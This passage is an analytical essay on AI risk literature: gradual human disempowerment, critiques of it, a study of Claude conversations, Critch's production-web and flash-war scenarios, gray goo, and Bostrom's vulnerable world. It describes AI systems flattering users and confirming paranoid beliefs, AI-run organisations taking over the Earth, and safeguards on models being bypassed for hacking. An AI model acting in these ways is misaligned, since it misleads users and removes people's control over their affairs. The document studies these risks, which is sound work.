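Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. A government that lives on taxes from skilled work has to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably willing to pay. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this kind of dependence helped make states more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues add that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after authoritarian governments began investing in education and the rule of law.

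Even a dictator needs police and soldiers. Their families live among the public, so a ruler who treats the public too badly risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during an uprising. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would remove both risks for the ruler, and automated surveillance could reveal a protest before it began. Judges and officials also use their own discretion, and many governments would gladly replace them with systems that are faster, take no bribes and build no rival centres of power.

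*Rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, are the closest existing comparison. A government with enough oil money does not have to bargain with taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Any government that taxed AI profits might be in the same position.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a good deal of their oil money on their citizens. These two countries are better evidence that people can lose political influence while remaining fairly comfortable. Norway has also earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Having democracy first may matter for AI too, since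 many rich countries already have strong democratic institutions.

### Why one system may not rescue another

If automation takes people's wages, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could make people less secure in another way. Today a government that angers its citizens risks losing their work and their taxes. Citizens who lived on state payments would no longer have that leverage, and they would risk losing their income if they angered the government. Redistribution would make the economy serve people again only as long as the state did, and the state would also be under pressure to rely on machines.

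They find the same difficulty elsewhere. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating what they see, but it would gain more power over what they think. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make the state more vulnerable to whoever influences the voters. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to sway governments and public attitudes, and AI companies already have reasons to oppose rules that would reduce their profits.

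The same links can also protect people. Governments eventually restricted smoking, for example, after scientists and campaigners changed public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that trouble in one system can spread to the others, but they do not show which effect would be stronger when all three start out serving people fairly well.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

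| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, but machines control most resources and make most decisions | People can't afford land, energy or food in a very rich economy |
| Culture | Human art flourishes on the margins of a culture made mostly by AI | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it works against them |
| State | Public services are good and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats people as a nuisance, under laws they cannot understand |

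Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. They would count a comfortable future in which people have no influence as an enormous loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees, at least if the machines are well aligned. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to let something better make the decisions.

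Hanson, Moravec and Critch had already described economies that do not need people. Kulveit and colleagues explain why the usual protections might weaken at the same time. Hanson advised people to own capital, and Moravec relied on taxes and elections. But property rights and elections need a state that upholds them, and that state has so far depended on people's work.

### Would honest advisers be enough?

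Christiano and Shulman had told Critch that well-aligned AI would warn people before a disaster. The notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* make a similar argument against Kulveit and colleagues. The notes argue that if machines own nothing, all the income from their work goes to people who own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If machines do earn wages, competition between copies will keep those wages low, or governments can tax the wages. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and the notes ask why they would keep competing until they lost everything when each could have a truthful, superintelligent adviser.

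On this view, gradual disempowerment either requires AI systems that work against their users' interests or ends with a small group of people holding all the power. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

One of the paper's authors answered a similar objection in the comments on a review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The author imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with a completely loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make the most convincing threats, and a government with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick. The author was unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

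The same author compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely look after their interests, but the representatives have to spend time on this while other people in the city get richer. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they run out of money for rent. The story assumes that looking after the monkeys is expensive. Christiano had argued that such care would cost almost nothing in an economy growing very fast, though it might still cost a lot in the early years.

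People may also not want good advice. A reader of Kulveit and colleagues suggested that an AI that follows its users' preferences cannot supply wisdom they do not want. If people prefer not to question a cherished belief, an obedient AI will not challenge it, and they may end up worse off even though the AI did what they asked. A developer could build an AI that pushes people to think harder, but then the developer rather than the user would decide what counts as wisdom.

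*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this into a stronger version of the theory it criticises. It imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models. Companies gain an advantage by using AI that spends some resources on aims of its own. People come to believe this is acceptable because the belief excuses what they are already doing. Although honest advice is available to everyone, they buy assistants that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. Some people still want truthful assistants, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

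Another reader asked Kulveit and colleagues for a plain story in which machines, rather than rich shareholders or dictators, end up in control. The reader did not see how the shareholders would lose their money, or why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people before building more machines. One of the authors replied that AI systems might gain legal rights, which he or she considered the most important change and the one likely to begin first. The same author was also interested in gradual disempowerment because it could make a sudden AI takeover more likely, as a race between developers does.

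The paper makes a better case that most people could lose power than that everyone could. If only the owners of AI companies and a few officials kept their influence, nearly everyone else would have lost theirs, even though the critics would be right about the theory.

### Rights without usefulness

Babies, people too ill to work and most pensioners have rights in democratic countries although the economy does not need their work. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review that largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, expresses doubt that paying taxes is what gives people political influence. It notes that the 47% of Americans whom presidential candidate Mitt Romney described in 2012 as paying no income tax could still vote. According to the review, the public's influence ultimately comes from what people could do if the government ignored them, including rebelling or refusing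 to work.

Most pensioners and children do not work but still have rights, so people who are not economically useful do not automatically lose theirs. But pensioners and children have relatives who work, workers expect to grow old themselves, and both groups live in societies that need most of their members. No country has had a population in which almost nobody was needed, so the protections these minorities have today are weak evidence about what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

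Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would have less to lose by taking rights away and less to gain by granting new ones. Their argument does not depend on rights disappearing at once. Laws, habits and moral beliefs could delay the loss of rights for a long time. How long depends partly on whether people recognise the danger while they still have enough influence to act.

### Could people take power back?

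People have often lost political influence to dictators, empires and occupying armies, and they have often regained it, so the paper's claim that gradual disempowerment would be effectively permanent needs separate support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

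Suppose a tax office uses AI to assess every return. If it still has trained staff, readable records and a law that lets it cancel the contract, it can return to human assessment. If the staff have left, nobody understands the records and every other office uses the same supplier, returning may take years. By this definition, the change is permanent only if nobody can rebuild what the office has lost, even with years to try.

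Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose the usual means of recovery at the same time. A strike works only if employers need the workers, and an uprising needs soldiers who might change sides. These are plausible reasons to expect recovery to become harder, but they do not show that it would become impossible, especially if some people still own machines or control part of the state.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic because the process is slow, so people will understand it better once it has started and can use AI to help them respond. It also questions whether AI could remain slightly misaligned for long, since millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve the problem or be so badly misaligned that the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. But slowness helps only if people notice the change, and relative disempowerment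 could look like prosperity for a long time.

### A society that resists

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the public does too little in the scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In her theory of *accumulative* AI risk, Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with many less severe harms that build up until society can no longer absorb a shock. Her main scenario combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. These harms make one another worse until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, the economy and the state may instead keep working very well without serving people.

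Jedlička thinks both theories treat technology as the main force in history. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it down. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The critique then describes several *social mechanisms*, meaning recurring processes that could send events in a different direction:

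- **Interpretation:** people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. If the public blames AI for job losses, the political effect may be the same even when the real cause was bad management.
- **Mobilisation:** English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry, and an opposing movement of people who have lost theirs.
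- **Early decisions that last:** Britain's parliament settled a conflict over railway widths in 1846, and the American Civil War helped to settle one in the United States. Early choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models, could also be hard to undo.
- **Different institutions:** Europe's stronger welfare states may cope better with job losses, while China's government can restrict AI more tightly. The same technology could therefore have different effects in different places.
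- **Attachment and resentment:** children in one home experiment became attached to small, wordless robots within days. Some people may defend the machines they have grown close to, while others rebel against machines that seem to limit their freedom.

Jedlička calls the most dramatic outcome a *social singularity*, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superintelligent AI before anyone has built it. If enough people believe such AI is coming and act to prevent it, they could make the prediction false.

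The criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about parties, unions or protest movements. But they discuss attempts to correct the process, and argue that redistribution and regulation may only move the problem. They answer the point about different countries by arguing that a state that restricts AI to protect its citizens may fall behind one that does not, so the most powerful countries could be those where people have the least influence. Jedlička would need to show that resistance can succeed despite this competition.

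The historical examples do not show that people would keep their power. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. The future conflicts in the critique do not show it either, since they might stop AI development, fail, or give governments an excuse to tighten control. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for many years before unrest interrupted them. The critique does make a gradual, uninterrupted loss of power seem less likely.

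Resistance would probably also work best early on. The screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed scripts from them.

### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

Researchers at Anthropic, with Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper, have looked for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI now. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

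If someone asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, the AI could mislead them about whether the forest contains endangered species, press them to value jobs over wildlife, or write a comment that doesn't express what they think. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as this kind of harm, since a sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want.

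A conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The second model's ratings came within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this is not a strict test because the scale has only four levels.

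Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. In some severe cases, the AI confirmed a user's belief that relatives or spies were following them. In others, users asked the AI to write romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

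Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had taken an action that did not fit their values. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had written. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but different people may have been sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

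Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This supports the worry that many people would choose a flattering assistant over a truthful one, but the support is limited because the ratings record what people liked at the time, not what they would choose after thinking about it.

None of this measures whether institutions need people less. Someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters may still have a job, a vote and an employer who needs them. A programmer may use AI with good judgment and still lose their job to it, and no chat transcript would show that. Software had one of the lowest rates in the study, but AI can also do that work well.

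Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI replaces people completely, workers who use AI will compete with workers who do not. If those who use AI win because they are faster, but let it make their value judgments, important work could express human values less and less while people are still doing it. The study does not test this idea, and testing it would require following people and organisations over time.

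### Modelling the process and defining control

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) models how a government might lose the ability to govern itself. AI systems draw attention to dramatic, short-term crises. Officials move money and analysts from long-term planning to emergencies, experienced planners leave, and human decisions start to look slow and poor compared with the AI's. The government then hands more decisions to AI and loses more expertise. Once expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than any official can justify.

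In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach that level in 15 to 20 years without safeguards. They still reach it with safeguards, but it takes 25 to 35 years if people can formally challenge decisions and important problems are guaranteed some attention. These simulated times depend on the model's assumptions, including that lost expertise is hard to rebuild, and are not evidence of how quickly real governments would decline.

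Writers on AI often warn about losing control without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach, and then to reach them reliably. This requires four things: the ability to choose and change goals; a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and helpers whose goals fit one's own.

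On this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining any. If a city relies on software to send out ambulances and the software fails, the city can no longer get patients to hospital, even though the software has not taken power. Control also depends on which person and which level we consider. For example, voters can lose control of a minister who still controls a department. Anyone who claims that "humanity" is losing control therefore has to say which people can no longer achieve which goals, which makes the argument about gradual disempowerment easier to state precisely.

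The loss of human authority is still hard to detect early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that armed forces could give up that authority in small steps, without anyone noticing until it is gone. For military AI, the paper calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, followed by studies that track the same systems over time.

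### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want better measurement first. They suggest recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much of what people read and watch is made by AI. The complexity of new laws could indicate whether citizens can still understand them. Each measure would need careful interpretation, because laws were hard to read long before AI, and a company's owners can remain in charge even if AI makes most of its decisions.

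Governments could also limit AI's influence directly, by requiring people to approve critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI profits to support human work. The second *Position* paper recommends taxing *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models process, and passing the tax early, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens. The tax would help people who lose their wages, but it would also give governments the kind of income that makes oil states independent of taxpayers. Passing it early does not solve that problem unless the same law also protects people's right to the money against later governments.

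A third approach is to give people more influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI systems whose work people can understand, and AI delegates that represent individuals. Sahoo would protect the budgets of long-term planning bodies, require human deliberation on major decisions even when AI is faster, and limit corporate money in politics. These measures are somewhat inefficient by design, so that people keep the skills and authority to govern.

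The inefficiency of limits on AI is also their main weakness. The more a rule reduces efficiency, the more companies and countries gain by evading it, and a country that follows it alone may lose ground to the rest. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They call for research on how to align whole societies of people and machines, but say that nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society, or a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

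## Destructive power in many hands

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to attack anyone else. But a world of many competing powers could also end suddenly if some of them had the means to destroy it. Drexler worried about both dangers in *Engines of Creation*. He pointed out that even brutal states have needed workers, and that a state with advanced machines might get rid of its people. The book is better known for a faster danger, that self-copying machines could escape and consume the living world.

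### Accident and intent

In molecular manufacturing as Drexler imagined it, machines called assemblers build things by putting molecules in place. An assembler that can build another assembler is a replicator. Suppose a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy does the same. In ten hours the number of replicators would double 36 times, turning one into about 69 billion. The copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials long before then.

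In the accident, replicators that can live on ordinary matter escape from a laboratory. Drexler noted that people already have trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies, and that replicators could be tougher and spread faster. This became known as the *gray goo* problem. The name has less to do with colour or texture than with Drexler's point that replicators might outcompete every living thing and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

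The same technology would make weapons cheap. A state that had assemblers before its rivals could quickly build a huge stock of ordinary weapons, or design programmed replicators that spread like germs. Unlike nuclear bombs, which need rare isotopes, replicators could be made from common elements. Besides destroying things as bombs do, tiny machines could spy on and control people. If the technology became cheap enough, small groups could use it too.

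Accidents are easier to prevent than deliberate attacks, because nobody wants them. Drexler proposed doing the riskiest work in small sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. These laboratories would not stop a government or group that wants to use replicators as weapons, so he also proposed *active shields*, automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system does with germs.

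### The retreat from gray goo

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), by Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, played down the danger of accidental runaway replicators. The Foresight Institute announced the paper in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) as a scientific response to an "overactive fear".

They argued mainly that a factory can be very productive without copying itself. The machines in a workshop can make the parts for a second workshop, even though no single machine can copy itself. If the owners keep doing this, their capacity grows exponentially, but it stops growing when they stop supplying materials and instructions. A factory that sits on a bench and runs on purified chemicals cannot move about, extract what it needs from its surroundings or carry its own instructions, all of which a runaway replicator would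 have to do.

Phoenix and Drexler thought such factories would also be simpler and more efficient than free-living replicators, so manufacturers would have little reason to build replicators. They did not claim that replicators were impossible, and they wanted governments to ban them. But they considered military competition the greater danger, because weapons would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract investment. In a newspaper article that month, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from strategic competition.

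In a letter added to a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that the public fear began with a misreading of the book. This is only partly fair, because although much of the chapter on dangers is about what states might do, the book also warns that we "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

### Factories that build factories

The 2004 argument relies on manufacturers having no use for a factory that gathers its own materials and copies itself without instructions. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch imagined competition giving them a use for such a factory. In the fastest version of his production web, a company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Developers use the software to build *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), programs that hold money and make deals without a manager. Dozens of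 DAOs exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company.

The DAOs run news sites that present them favourably. One of them builds free homes, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. The DAOs also get the nuclear powers to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to visit some of the leaders. Early in the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that mine materials, make goods and build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more each day until its resources run out.

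Five new factories plus the original make six, so the number grows sixfold each day. If each of the three DAOs starts with one factory, the total after t days is

N = 3 × 6^t

which comes to about 181 million after ten days. This assumes that no factory runs out of materials and that new ones start building the next day. If they started as soon as they were finished, growth would be even faster.

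Several things would slow this down well before day ten. If each factory occupies one hectare, 181 million of them would cover 1.8 million square kilometres, slightly more than Libya. But factories in the middle of a built-up area have no unused land beside them, so new ones have to go at the edge or somewhere far away. If the edge moves outward by v kilometres a day, the area after t days is π(vt)², which grows much more slowly than 6^t. At 10 kilometres a day, three such circles would cover about 94,000 square kilometres after ten days, roughly a twentieth of the 1.8 million. Building at distant sites would avoid this limit, but moving materials there would take time, vehicles and fuel.

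Energy is another limit, because breaking down and rebuilding matter releases heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) estimated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the living world, and that faster ones would be easier to detect. There would therefore be time to respond if someone was watching and had a defence ready.

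Critch calls gray goo an even faster variant of his story, in which the factories are microscopic. The large factories in his main story would be easy to see, but by the time they appear, people depend on the DAOs and mostly like them, so governments are slow to object. The three DAOs avoid a war by dividing the Earth between them, and each fortifies its sector in case the others attack later. Critch thinks one dominant power could build such factories too, but competition makes them more likely because it favours whoever produces fastest.

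Critch's story is consistent with Phoenix and Drexler's argument that useful factories could be safe, because it describes organisations that would not choose safe ones. But his DAOs go from bargaining software to robot mines in about a year, and they succeed only if nearly everyone accepts their gifts. The danger from self-copying factories is more plausible if it develops slowly enough for each step to be profitable.

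### Wars that start by mistake

Critch uses the term *flash war* for a war that starts when two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, each promises to annihilate the other if it detects an attack, and one of the systems malfunctions. Such a war can start whether officials order the retaliation or the system launches it automatically.

The danger grows with the number of countries that build such systems. Suppose each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake, independently of the others. With two countries, the chance of at least one such war over 50 years is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With nine countries, the number that have nuclear weapons today, it is 1 − 0.999^450, or about 36%, and no single government could lower that much by improving its own system.

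A slow war would give people more chances to make peace, but Critch warns that it could still be fatal if each side kept building autonomous weapons that targeted the other's citizens.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom generalised dangers of this kind by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

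According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

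Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from common household materials. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.

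Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city. Bostrom calls those who would do such things, even at great cost to themselves, the *apocalyptic residual*. If N people have the ability and a fraction p of them would use it, we should expect about N × p attacks, so the danger can grow as more people gain the ability, even if no one becomes more violent. If p is one in a million, there will probably be no attacks when 10,000 people have the ability, but about 500 when 500 million do.

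The risk also depends on how much harm one attack can do. If a small team needed a year to build a crude bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could produce a sufficiently deadly disease, a single success could kill billions.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, which cover most of the dangers that Drexler and Critch wrote about:

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Related case |
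|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Replicators in the hands of a small group |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reasons to do something that could devastate the world | A nuclear first strike that prevents any reply | Arms races and flash wars |
| 2b | Many actors each have reasons to do slight damage | Much more severe global warming | The production web |
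| 0 | A technology carries a risk nobody noticed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Gray goo, if nobody had foreseen it |

Competition can also cause accidents. In 1942, scientists in the American nuclear weapons programme worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations correctly ruled this out. In 1954, however, other scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release energy equal to 6 megatons of TNT, and it released 15 because they had misunderstood one of its ingredients. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the wartime programme would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would count the result as type 2a, because the scientists would have waited without a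 race.

He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, prevent crimes much more effectively, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and extremely harmful. Narrower measures could help, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines to anyone. General protection against type 1 would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, perhaps before the dangerous technology existed.

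Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Like his earlier work on evolution, his argument gives a reason to want a more unipolar world. That world would still face the danger Drexler described in 1986, that a government able to watch everyone could use that power to oppress them.

### Living beside hostile systems

People can close some vulnerabilities by inventing protections they can afford. Drexler relied on this possibility in his 2019 report when he argued that people could live safely alongside superintelligent systems that did not share their values. People would use the superhuman services that he expected to come first to design and install defences before hostile systems appeared.

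Preparation would begin with some teams of AI systems inventing attacks and others trying to block them. The simulations would resolve any uncertainty about physics in the attackers' favour, while the defenders would get far more resources. Once a defence worked by a wide margin, people would put it into service. Surveillance would then track the physical resources of every person or system they did not trust, to estimate the most each could do, and security forces would step in if that maximum became dangerous.

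This differs from the arrangement that produces flash wars. Countries now defend themselves largely by threatening to attack, so one country's defences frighten its neighbours into building more weapons. Drexler wanted defences that could block an attack but could not be used to make one. In that respect his proposal resembles the active shields of 1986, with AI services designing the defences.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

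- Defenders have superhuman services for long enough to use them before hostile systems appear, and nobody stops them from preparing.
- They can devote far more resources to defence than attackers can to attack.
- With that advantage, some effective defence exists. Bostrom notes that for nuclear weapons there may not be one.
- Surveillance can detect enough to put a reliable limit on what attackers can do.
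- Powerful countries agree on who runs the defences and trust them to be impartial.

Drexler acknowledged that he had only sketched a goal, and that reaching it raised hard questions about law, enforcement and the interests of powerful countries. The last assumption is perhaps the hardest to satisfy. A security service that could stop anyone on Earth from becoming a threat would nearly meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if many companies and governments remained beneath it.

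### Downloadable models and software flaws

Computer security provides some evidence about both ideas, because AI that finds flaws in software can help people fix or exploit them. A *closed* model stays on its developer's computers, where the developer can refuse requests and cut off users. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, after which the developer cannot enforce any restrictions. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that a safety organisation gave it.

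The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on tests by the research group Epoch AI. The two groups use different tests, so Barry's figure does not mean that the gap had widened again. His figure is about twice the 93 days that Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found on general benchmarks.

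These results support Bostrom's concern about how abilities spread. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, to mean that nobody can now limit powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions. But exploiting most software flaws could not devastate civilisation in Bostrom's sense, so cybersecurity is better evidence of how fast dangerous abilities spread than of how much harm they could do.

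Drexler's answer requires defenders to use their lead of six and a half months, or about 200 days. If programmers take 30 days to repair a flaw that a closed model finds, and users take another 120 days to install the repair, they finish 50 days before open models catch up. Users who update only once a year would miss that deadline. The real margin is smaller, because attackers can learn from the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which researchers found that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Criminals may also get past the safeguards on closed models, in which case they do not have to wait for open models to catch up.

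So many critical software flaws became public in October 2026 that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives the example of PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language PHP. Lambert describes this as the time when AI's risks to computer security started to become real.

A wave of disclosures does not necessarily lead to more damage, because defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it. At the end of the month, a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was also reported. Lambert did not treat this as good evidence of new harm to society, because hackers have been breaking into cryptocurrency companies for many years.

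Lambert's best guess was that more people and resources were going into repairs, as Drexler's answer requires. Lambert took the strain on the specialists who respond to attacks as a sign that the system was working. He expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. If so, defenders will need enough people to install the repairs as well as enough AI to find the flaws.

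Drexler pointed out in 2019 that mathematicians could already prove some operating systems secure. Seven years later, most websites still depended on software without such proofs. Replacing that software takes money and work, and a website's owner may see no benefit until someone attacks.

Software is also relatively easy to defend. Once programmers have written a fix, they can send it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Protection against a new disease or a physical weapon would take factories, materials and people to deliver it, and an attacker might need to succeed only once.

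## Inherited or rediscovered

By 2025, people who study AI risk were again writing about automated companies, falling wages and states that no longer need their citizens. They may have taken these ideas from Moravec, Drexler and Hanson, or worked them out for themselves. If they inherited the ideas, their agreement with the earlier writers deserves less weight, because they are mostly repeating the original reasoning. If they reached the ideas separately, from different starting points, the ideas are less likely to be quirks of one person's outlook, although everyone could still be wrong.

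### How to tell the difference

The clearest sign of inheritance is that the same person wrote both works. A citation is nearly as good, provided it is for the idea in question. Acknowledgements and shared workplaces show that people could have exchanged ideas, but not which ideas they exchanged. Shared vocabulary helps if it is distinctive. Drexler made the phrase "gray goo" famous, whereas any programmer might write about modules.

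Rediscovery is harder to show than inheritance, because it requires showing that the later author did not get the idea from the earlier one. It is most plausible when the two had no contact, came from different disciplines and used different terms.

Some cases fall between inheritance and rediscovery. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the theory of natural selection separately but not completely independently, since both said that reading Malthus on population had helped them. Hanson's account of copied workers and Korinek's account of artificial agents also both draw partly on Malthus.

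The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that repeated discovery is normal in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that two or more people made independently. In Merton's view, once the necessary knowledge is widely available and enough people are working on a problem, someone will probably solve it, and if that person had not, another would have. Many rediscoveries go unrecorded because researchers who find their result already in print usually drop the work. On this account, someone after Moravec would probably have noticed independently that companies might one day run without staff.

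Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source, and later readers may not know it had one. In the preface to his 2019 report, Drexler admits that he made little effort to assign credit, and he warns that ideas which seem natural or obvious "very likely have uncited antecedents".

A missing citation is stronger evidence of rediscovery in a field where people usually cite their sources. Suppose we think inheritance and rediscovery are equally likely before looking at the references. If 90% of people who inherit an idea cite its source, a missing citation lowers the chance of inheritance from 50% to about 9%. If 20% do, because most learn the idea from conversations and shared drafts, the chance falls only to about 44%.

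AI safety has been closer to the second kind of field. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists eighteen people with whom Critch had discussed AI's threat to human survival for at least three hours at a stretch. The year before, Drexler had thanked Critch, Krueger and eleven of the eighteen, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Shah and Stuart Russell. Yet the references in ARCHES include nothing by Drexler.

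### The record

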